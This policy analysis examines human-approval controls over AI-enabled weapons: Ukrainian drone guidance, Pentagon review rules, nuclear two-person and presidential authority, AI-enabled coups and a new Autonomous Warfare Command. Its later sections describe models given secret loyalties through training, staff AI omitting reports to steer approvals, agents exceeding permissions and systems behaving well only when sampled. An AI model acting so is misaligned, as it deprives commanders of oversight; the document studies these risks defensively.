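- **Before and after.** CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, estimates that autonomous navigation raises success from 10 to 20 percent to 70 to 80 percent. It adds that precision is not very high when forces expect a hit within a "reasonable radius".
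- **Predictions and sales claims.** The official who spoke to Reuters predicted about 80 percent with AI. Developers later claimed the same rate, but frontline commanders reported mixed results, according to Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), a summary of a Forbes article.
- **Trials and combat.** A guidance module called TFL-1, which costs less than $100, hit its target in all ten early test launches. A Ukrainian brigade then reported success in about half of its first 20 combat uses, according to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*.

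The TFL-1 figures are the closest to a measurement, and they show why trials are a poor guide to combat. The module hit ten times in a row in trials but succeeded in only ten of 20 combat uses. If its true success rate in the trials had been 50 percent, the chance of ten hits in a row would have been about one in 1,000, so combat was almost certainly harder. But 20 uses are too few for a precise estimate, since ten successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 27 to 73 percent. The brigade also published no comparison with similar drones flown by similar pilots without the module.

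How many more drones a force needs if it must keep a link until impact depends heavily on which hit rates are right. Hitting 100 targets takes about 667 ordinary drones at a 15 percent success rate and 133 guided ones at 75 percent, the midpoints of the CSIS ranges. At those rates, requiring the link means using five times as many drones. But if ordinary drones hit 40 percent of the time and guided ones 50 percent, the totals are 250 and 200, a difference of only a quarter. For some targets, no number of ordinary drones may be enough. A pilot told Reuters that a strike 20 kilometers away would have been impossible without the guidance (*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, 2025).

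None of these figures measures how much speed or fighting power is lost to human approval itself. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reported in June 2025 that such drones still needed an operator for tasks like identifying the target, and generally needed some communication. In a typical attack, the pilot picks a target while the communication link works, the software locks on, and the drone can then continue its attack even if the link fails. A second person sitting beside the pilot could approve the lock-on without any extra link.

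Better software can leave more time for that second look. CSIS says the range of target recognition has increased from 300 meters to an average of 1 kilometer in combat. A drone flying at 25 meters a second covers 300 meters in 12 seconds and 1 kilometer in 40. If the two people at the console spent 10 seconds agreeing on a target, they would have 30 seconds left to lock on at the longer range, compared with 2 seconds at 300 meters.

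An approver at a distant headquarters reduces speed and fighting power more than a nearby one, because the request also has to travel over a second link. If each link works 80 percent of the time and the links fail independently, both work only 64 percent of the time.

Ukraine avoids the problem with its longer-range drones by giving approval earlier. According to the defense ministry in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), operators fly the drones to a designated target grid, where onboard software takes over navigation and targeting. Jamming inside the grid can't block an approval that has already been given, but the person who chose the grid may not know what has entered it since.

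Ukraine thought terminal guidance was worth buying. By one estimate in Breaking Defense (2025), the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought that year to have AI guidance, up from 0.5 percent. That goal does not show how many drones arrived or how well they worked.

### Delay in fielding new weapons

No public figure exists for how long senior review under Directive 3000.09 takes, and the Pentagon has generally not discussed its timing, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Breaking Defense (2023) recounted that in 2019, seven years after the first directive, a spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. The review itself therefore cannot have delayed any weapon during those years.

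The review may still have discouraged people from proposing systems that would need it. Horowitz calls it a "simple checklist" that places no undue burden on the services, but he also says that myths about a ban create "imaginary — and then real — barriers". If he is right, explaining the rules clearly to the public would speed up development more than dropping an approval would. His office was responsible for the policy, so his account is informed but not neutral.

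Replicator is a useful test of what slows the Pentagon down. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced the program in August 2023, aiming to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years. T.S. Allen, who had directed the program's first phase, discussed its progress when the deadline came, on a panel recorded in the Brookings Institution's *Replicator and Beyond* (2025). He said that hundreds of drones had reached the troops by the time he left a couple of months earlier, and that thousands more were on contract.

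Allen and Aditi Kumar, another former manager, described several obstacles. The department's data was so scattered that the team spent about six months bringing it together before it could develop the software. Doing steps in parallel required new handoffs between offices that had never worked together. Kumar at first thought mainly about getting more hardware out, and later wished she had paid attention to software earlier. These obstacles would have remained even if the Pentagon had abolished senior review, though the review may have mattered in the parts of Replicator that are still secret.

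Other American weapons are slow to deliver for reasons unrelated to autonomy. *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), from Congress's audit office, GAO, found that some programs had chosen a fast acquisition route with technology that was not ready for it. The largest programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, according to Air Force Times's report on the assessment. A senior review lasting six months in total would account for about 4 percent of that time.

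The same six months could be crippling for software. A drone whose recognition model changes every month would be six versions behind by the time officials approved it. In *Winning by the Rules*, Wood and Hamilton (2026) argue that cutting bureaucracy would not solve this, because testing a machine-learning system can take longer than building the next version. A defect found at the end also forces engineers to redo every version built on top of it. Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defense companies, available when the company wants advice, so that checking runs alongside development. The three officials would then find fewer unexpected problems, but they would still need the power to refuse approval, because a company can ignore its advisers.

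Pressure for speed is growing. On December 2, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that two months after Hegseth proposed a command for autonomous warfare, the Pentagon had set deadlines for establishing it.

### An enemy without such rules

Many officers fear that an enemy who skips these controls will win the exchange. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that some senior American military and defense leaders have said the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. When Bajak (2023) described the race to build drone swarms in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, China, Russia and Iran had not signed an American-sponsored pledge on responsible military AI.

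The argument is most convincing when both sides are jamming. If one side's drones need a link until they strike and hit 15 percent of the time, while the other side's choose their own targets and hit 60 percent of the time, the first side needs four times as many drones to do the same damage. The United States could not count on having them, because China could out-produce it, as David Berger, a former commandant of the Marine Corps, said at the Brookings panel. Early losses also compound, because a launcher destroyed in the first minute cannot fire in the tenth. An enemy that updates its software weekly can adapt to new decoys while a slower force is still testing its response.

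Horowitz replies that people can exercise their judgment before launch. In his example, a commander authorizes the use of force and an operator launches an air-to-air missile, whose software then finds an enemy aircraft with no further contact. Existing radar-guided missiles work roughly this way. A second approval at launch would not depend on a link to the missile in flight. If that approval took 20 seconds before a ten-minute flight, an enemy would gain almost nothing by skipping it. Delay matters even less for bridges, depots and other planned targets, which make up much of an air campaign.

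Mistakes also reduce fighting power. In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the coalition lost two jets and then, by Hawley's account, the use of the Patriot. After a strike like the one on the Minab school, a government can lose the support of allies whose bases and airspace it needs. Even an enemy that doesn't care about foreign opinion loses aircraft when it shoots down its own by mistake.

Human judgment prevents only some mistakes. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for human judgment, using the example of a mistaken shooting by American soldiers in Afghanistan in August 2009. His Ranger platoon was 20 hours into a firefight, and an exhausted second approver in the same fight might have made the same error.

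The fear of an enemy without such controls is therefore a good reason not to require a live link for every attack, or two people for every shot in a mass raid, but a poor one for skipping a second check on a planned target. Early approval also has a drawback, because conditions in the search area can change after launch. Horowitz partly acknowledges this when he says that autonomous weapons are easier to imagine on "cleaner" battlefields. Attacking enemy bombers over the ocean, for example, is a much simpler problem than attacking tanks in a town.

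### Where a second approval is affordable

The delay and staffing these controls require can vary widely within one type of mission. Two officers can approve a swarm's area, time limit and target types before launch, and even a ten-minute discussion happens only once. If officers must instead approve each target, and 100 drones each find one within the same two minutes, the force needs 50 decisions a minute. If each two-officer cell can make three decisions a minute, that requires 17 cells, or 34 officers, all with working links.

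Domestic use is usually the easiest case for these controls. Vincent reported that Hegseth's September counter-drone memo covers bases and critical infrastructure inside the United States. A small drone approaching such a site at 15 meters a second from 3 kilometers away takes 200 seconds to arrive. That leaves time for a second officer to call air traffic controllers, and phone lines should be working in peacetime. The drone may belong to a hobbyist, and a missile fired at the wrong aircraft could kill the government's own citizens.

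| Mission | Main cost of a second approval | Where it is cheap | Where it is prohibitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point defense of a ship or base | Seconds, and queues in a mass attack | A lone slow drone seen far away, or limits on automatic fire set before an attack | A missile seconds from impact, or separate approval of every shot in a mass attack |
| Planned strike | Reviewers' working hours | Nearly always, because a building stays where it is | Rarely, mainly if new targets outnumber what trained reviewers can check |
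| Hunting mobile targets | Escaped targets and dependence on a link | Before launch, or beside the pilot before the drone locks on | From a distant headquarters over a jammed link |
| Swarm attack | People and links for many decisions at once | One approval of the area, time and target types before launch | Two people approving each target as the drones find it |
| Domestic use | A minute or two of delay | An unidentified drone that is still minutes away, with phones working | The last seconds before an armed drone reaches a crowd |

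## What do these controls actually constrain?

A control is worth its delay and staffing only if it stops a danger the force faces. Five dangers matter most for AI-enabled conventional weapons. A weapon may misidentify its target or malfunction. One operator may make a mistake or go rogue. An enemy or thief may capture weapons and use them. A leader may order unlawful force. And AI systems that do headquarters staff work, such as sorting intelligence and drafting plans, may drift from their commanders' intent or act against it.

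The table rates each control on its own, assuming it works as designed. "Strong" means the control would stop most cases, "partial" means it would stop some important ones, and "little" means it would help only slightly.

| Control | Misidentification or malfunction | One mistaken or rogue operator | Captured weapons | Leader ordering unlawful force | Staff AI that drifts or disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
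| Senior review | Partial | Little | Little | None | Little |
| Authorization points | Partial | Partial | None | Little | Little |
| Coded arming lock | Little | Partial | Strong | None | Partial |
| Machine veto | Partial | Partial | Little | Little | Partial |
| Two-person approval | Partial | Strong | None | Little | Little |

### Errors, rogue operators and thieves

The four controls that rate "partial" against misidentification and malfunction catch different errors. Senior review can find a design flaw before any unit has the weapon, but it cannot catch a database entry that goes out of date years later. A person at a late authorization point can check a live image of the target, though people who see a machine's recommendation first tend to accept it. A veto can block a strike on a hospital on its list, but not on an ordinary family home. A second approver helps only if they have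 separate evidence, which the Patriot crews lacked in 2003. The coded lock helps least because it cannot distinguish a howitzer from a tractor, but it can prevent a drone that strays outside the approved area from arming there.

Two-person approval works best against a single bad operator, the danger the nuclear two-person rule addresses. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept for Nuclear Explosive Operations* requires both people to have technical knowledge of the task. An officer who approves drone strikes without understanding the software would not meet that standard.

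The "strong" rating also assumes that the weapon physically cannot fire without both people. If an authorization point exists only in written procedures, it can catch an honest mistake, but a rogue operator will skip it. A coded lock stops a rogue operator who cannot get a signature, but it doesn't stop an operator with a valid signature from picking the wrong vehicle. A veto blocks an attack on a listed hospital whether the operator is confused or malicious, but it doesn't stop a rogue operator from firing at a house that isn't on the list. Senior review helps slightly by requiring clear controls and adequate training.

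Authorization points and two-person approval don't stop thieves from using captured weapons unless a lock enforces them, because thieves can ignore procedures. Locks are strong mainly on munitions whose seekers and fuzes are hard to replace, since a captor with a workshop could put new electronics in a $500 drone. A captor could also remove a veto mechanism. Senior review rates "little" instead of "none" because the officials can insist that a weapon resist tampering.

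### The president has no second key

Nuclear two-person rules bind the people who carry out a launch order, but the US president can give one without anyone's agreement. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* says this sole authority rests largely on policy tradition and traces it to a 1948 National Security Council paper. The Congressional Research Service states that neither the military nor Congress can overrule a launch order. In 2021 General Mark Milley, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he was part of the "chain of communication", not the chain of command. His job would have been to help authenticate the order and make sure the president was fully informed.

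The system works this way because its designers feared a surprise attack. A missile from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes and one from a nearby submarine in half that time, which might leave the president less than 10 minutes to decide. The former CIA director Michael Hayden said the system is "not designed to debate the decision". Presidents do consult advisers, but those advisers are not keyholders, because the president can ignore them. CSIS's *A Sobering Duty*, a study of how each president dealt with this authority, found that presidents did not always take the advice they were given.

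The remaining constraint is the duty to refuse an illegal order. General Robert Kehler, a former head of US nuclear forces, told senators in 2017 that officers could refuse such orders, as PBS's *Ex-general says nuclear launch order can be refused* (2017) reported. Brian McKeon, an Obama administration official, told the same hearing that objections should come from senior officers and the defense secretary, not the young officers at the launch controls, according to The Hill's *Retired general says officers can refuse nuclear strike order, but process murky*. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

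Executive Functions' *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons*, written during the 2026 war with Iran, is more pessimistic. It expresses doubt that subordinates would now refuse an illegal order, because the administration's lawyers have tended to approve whatever the president wants. It also cites a possible precedent from 1974, when Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him or the secretary of state before carrying out a launch order from President Nixon. Historians still dispute what Schlesinger said, and he had no legal power to intervene.

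The nuclear rules do not constrain the leader at the top, and an army that copied them for its drones would copy that gap. Requiring two officers to sign a mission means that either might refuse an unlawful one, and an authorization point leaves a record of who approved it. These controls help, but both officers answer to the leader, who can replace them. Senior review does not close the gap, because a weapon that passes every test can still fire on a lawful protest. A veto could in principle stop a weapon from firing on a crowd, but a leader who controls the veto's rules can have them changed.

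A coded lock might even make matters worse. A leader who had seized power illegally could disarm the units that opposed him, by not sending them authorizations.

### Armies that need few soldiers

Conventional forces need many people to operate, which has always been a check on their use that nuclear forces mostly lack. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that automation could remove this check. Even dictators depend on soldiers to use force and officials to run the state, and enough of these people may refuse to stop them from acting. If machines replace these people, one person could command a force without anyone else's consent.

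Invented numbers illustrate how much this could matter. Suppose an unlawful order succeeds only if at least 60 of 100 soldiers obey, and each independently obeys with probability one half. The order then succeeds about 3 percent of the time. Now suppose five operators can run an equivalent drone force. The leader can choose five loyalists, and if each obeys with probability 0.95, all five obey 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵). Real soldiers influence one another, so the 3 percent is too precise, but the leader could choose the operators regardless. Requiring a sixth loyalist to countersign would lower the order's chance of success only from 77 to 74 percent.

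Davidson and colleagues describe three routes to such a coup. A head of state could demand military AI that puts his commands first. Someone with access to a model's training could give it a *secret loyalty*, so that it appears to serve everyone but would act for one person at the decisive moment. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it for planning and cyberattacks. A coup would not require automating the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other units stayed out.

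Senior review may help against secret loyalties, but ordinary tests would probably miss a loyalty that showed itself only under rare conditions. A reader of the LessWrong version warned that a coup attempt using AI would also make it easy for a misaligned system, one with aims of its own, to take over, because the leader would have to trust the AI with power and couldn't easily use people to keep it in check.

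The proposed remedies mostly aim to spread control. AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help anyone seize power, and outside experts should test them for hidden loyalties. Developers should share powerful capabilities among several independent bodies, so that no small group has them alone. For a drone force, this could mean buying software from more than one company and dividing the weapons among commands with separate keys. Two-person approval would then help only if the leader had not picked both people.

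One objection is that armies are nowhere near this point, because drones still need people to launch, repair and supply them, and those people could refuse too. Their ability to refuse is a real check on a long campaign, but a less reliable one on a coup, which may need only the drones already fueled and armed that morning.

Human soldiers are also easy to overrate as a check on unlawful violence. At My Lai in 1968, American troops massacred Vietnamese villagers, and a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, had to land and confront them. War on the Rocks raises the possibility that a drone overhead could one day challenge an unlawful act, as Thompson did. If it could, automation might add a check as well as remove one. But a drone would intervene only if its designers and commanders had allowed it to, whereas Thompson could see what was happening and decide for himself.

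Current US policy emphasizes obedience. The Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026) reports that NSPM-11 told the Pentagon to update its autonomy directive so that AI respects the chain of command. A perfectly obedient system would be less likely to act on its own, but it would also carry out an unlawful order from the top. A system that refuses unlawful orders has to judge which orders are unlawful, and it can make mistakes or be deceived by an enemy. A short, congressionally approved list of orders to refuse, such as orders to fire on people in American cities, would require much less judgment than a general instruction to obey the law.

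### Who would choose the keyholders?

Any proposal to check a president must contend with civilian supremacy, the principle that elected leaders control the armed forces. Graham Parsons has argued in Lawfare that officers must disobey civilian authority in some extraordinary circumstances. Smith (2025) replied in *The Dangerous Appeal of Military Insubordination*, attacking the idea that officers may resist lawful orders. An officer who can block a president's lawful decisions holds political power that nobody voted for. The same objection would apply to a machine that refused orders on grounds its designers had chosen.

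The objection that a second keyholder undermines civilian control is much weaker if that keyholder is also an elected civilian. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How to Limit the President’s Single-handed Authority* (2020) proposes that any presidential order to use nuclear weapons require the agreement of two other officials, normally from the top of the line of succession. The first three in line are the vice president, the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate, all elected officials whom the president cannot fire. The two officials would each answer yes or no, and could refuse because the order was illegal, the president seemed unfit or the launch was unwise.

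The government already tracks where these officials are so that it can swear in a successor. If an attack made two of them unreachable, the president could act with the approval of one, or alone. This is a k-of-n rule in which k, the number of approvals required, falls when keyholders are missing. It protects positive control, but someone has to judge honestly whether the others are out of reach, and that person should not be the president.

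At the 2017 hearing, McKeon and Feaver both questioned requiring another official's approval because it could compromise deterrence, The Washington Times (2017) reported. That worry applies mainly to retaliation. According to the Congressional Research Service, even people who want Congress to have a say agree that a president under nuclear attack would have no time to ask. Several bills introduced in 2025 concern first use instead. A Speaker from the opposing party might also refuse approval for partisan reasons, and a vice president may be too loyal to refuse.

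The Speaker could consider one nuclear launch but not a thousand conventional targets a day. An outside keyholder's approval would therefore have to be reserved for much rarer decisions, such as first using armed autonomous weapons inside the United States or releasing more than a set number of them at once. Such a rule addresses a different danger and would not have protected the school in Minab.

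How keyholders are chosen matters as much as how many there are. Keyholders whom the president appoints will tend to share the president's views and can lose their jobs. Giving keys to military officers raises the objection that it undermines civilian supremacy, and company executives answer to shareholders. Judges are independent, but courts are slow and know little about a battle under way. If members of Congress held keys to individual operations, a president would argue that they were taking over executive power, the same objection raised by the committee veto in the Reed-Coons bill. No choice avoids all of these problems, though the power to block an attack is less dangerous if misused than the power to order one.

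### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is about to make some of these choices. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, with "service-like authorities" (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). It would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, 2026). Combatant commands are the top-level headquarters that direct forces from several services. Some cover a region, such as the Indo-Pacific, while others perform one function everywhere, such as transport (Inside Government Contracts, *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare*, 2026).

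The plan has grown quickly. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that Hegseth told Congress in April about a smaller command under an existing one. That month U.S. Southern Command, which covers Latin America, set up its own autonomous warfare command (*Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The larger version now planned is due to reach initial capability by October 1, 2027.

Orders would normally go from the president to the defense secretary and then to the combatant commander. No one outside that line would have to agree. It is less clear which commander would send the drones to attack. The approved mission, as Vincent quotes it, is mostly about building and sustaining cheap unmanned systems, but it also includes delivering "persistent combat power". The new headquarters could direct attacks itself, or it could resemble Special Operations Command, which has its own budget and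 buys its own equipment but usually hands its troops to regional commanders for operations.

The second arrangement would concentrate far more power. Hegseth has said he wants to "fuse procurement with operations at scale". This could get better drones to the troops sooner, but one officer would then buy the weapons, shape their software and order their use. Senior review, by contrast, requires three people with different jobs to agree.

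A second approval could sit in at least three places:

- **Between the new command and a regional one.** The new command would sign for the software version and the number of drones, and the regional commander would sign for the mission. Each knows things that the other does not, so this would help against mistakes and against a rogue officer on either side. Both still answer to the same secretary and president.
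- **Among the services.** Each service will also create its own component command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. Releasing a very large force could require signatures from, say, three of four components. A president could dismiss officers who refused, but replacing two of them would take time and attract attention.
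- **Outside the chain of command.** For armed use inside the United States, the second key could belong to the governor of the state concerned, whom the president cannot fire.

Of the three keys, only the governor's would constrain a president directly, but a governor could also use it to block the enforcement of civil rights. In 1957 President Eisenhower sent the 101st Airborne Division to Little Rock, Arkansas, against the governor's wishes, to protect Black students entering a white high school. A governor with a key could have stopped him. Limiting the key to armed autonomous weapons would reduce this problem, because a president could still send soldiers, who can use their own judgment.

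Congress could settle the matter, because a new combatant command needs legislation. The officials setting it up planned to consult Congress by December 31, 2026 and to send the president a nominee for commander by January 7, 2027. But according to their memo, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" without legislation, so much of the command might take shape anyway. Vincent's accounts of the announcement and the memo mention no second approval. The Army is also creating a separate command for autonomous systems (Scanlon, 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*). That might spread control among more headquarters or just add another headquarters under the same secretary.

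### When software chooses what the keyholders see

People can hold every formal key and still lose control of the outcome if software decides which requests and options reach them. The Pentagon's Agent Network could create this risk. Its AI agents continuously scan intelligence and turn it into options for commanders "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The Pentagon says that the system does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

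Suppose such a system reads 2,000 reports overnight and offers a general three options in the morning, all of them air strikes. It leaves out a fourth option, waiting six hours for a better satellite image, because its developers tuned it on exercises that rewarded destroying targets quickly. The general chooses freely among the three, a lawyer finds the choice lawful, two officers sign, and the coded lock accepts their signatures. Every control has worked and people have made every formal decision, but none of them decided to strike that morning rather than wait.

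Without forging an order, an AI system could get an officer to approve one by leaving out the one report that would have made the officer refuse. This could happen without hostile intent if the system was trained toward a goal slightly different from its commander's. A misaligned system could also do it on purpose. AI agents have sometimes exceeded the permissions people gave them, so commanders cannot assume that a system will stay within its assigned role.

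Most of the controls do little about this. Senior review covers weapons but generally not staff software. An officer at an authorization point can reject a bad request but cannot approve a better one that never arrived. A second approver who reads the same summary is missing the same information. A ban might not help either. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) proposes prohibiting "AI generals" that direct human soldiers, but the general in the example is human.

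The lock and the veto do somewhat better. Staff software cannot arm a drone without a valid signature, provided the keys are on separate devices that the software cannot access. Those devices should also display the search area and time limit directly from the file the officer is signing. If the staff software generates the display, an officer might think a mission covers 20 square kilometers when the signed file allows 200. A veto can block an attack on a hospital no matter where the order came from, but only if it has its own sensors and a list of protected sites that the staff software cannot edit.

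Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that people exercise control mainly through choices made before the moment of decision, such as how much risk of civilian harm a system should accept, because operators under time pressure will not make such choices consistently. That is a good reason to make them in advance. But doing so also gives the people who set the priorities of staff software some of a keyholder's power, and senior officials do not have to approve their work as they would a new autonomous weapon.

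*When human in the loop isn't the same as human control* cites research by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz on automation in nuclear early warning, where people can also end up "out of the loop". The paper concludes that if human control can fail in a system rehearsed so carefully, there is no reason to expect it to hold in conventional war, which is faster and messier. This is slightly too strong, because nuclear crews can learn only from exercises, whereas conventional forces make many more real decisions and can learn from those, though only if somebody looks at what the software left out.

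A headquarters could check what the software filters out by sampling the reports it discards. Suppose the commander would have wanted to see 2 percent of them. If analysts read 150 discarded reports chosen at random, they have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that the commander would have wanted (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). In some cases, a small human team could also write its own options before seeing the software's. If the team often proposes waiting and the software never does, the commander can see that the software's options have drifted toward action.

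Checking the software's work takes people, and staff software is attractive because it needs fewer of them. American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures* (2025) describes headquarters that have kept growing to handle more information, with diminishing returns. The Army corps that ran its targeting through Maven with about 20 people could add ten analysts to check the software and still need far fewer people than the 2003 targeting cell did. A separate office should choose the sample of cases to check after the software has finished its work, so that a system acting against its commanders cannot behave well only in those cases.
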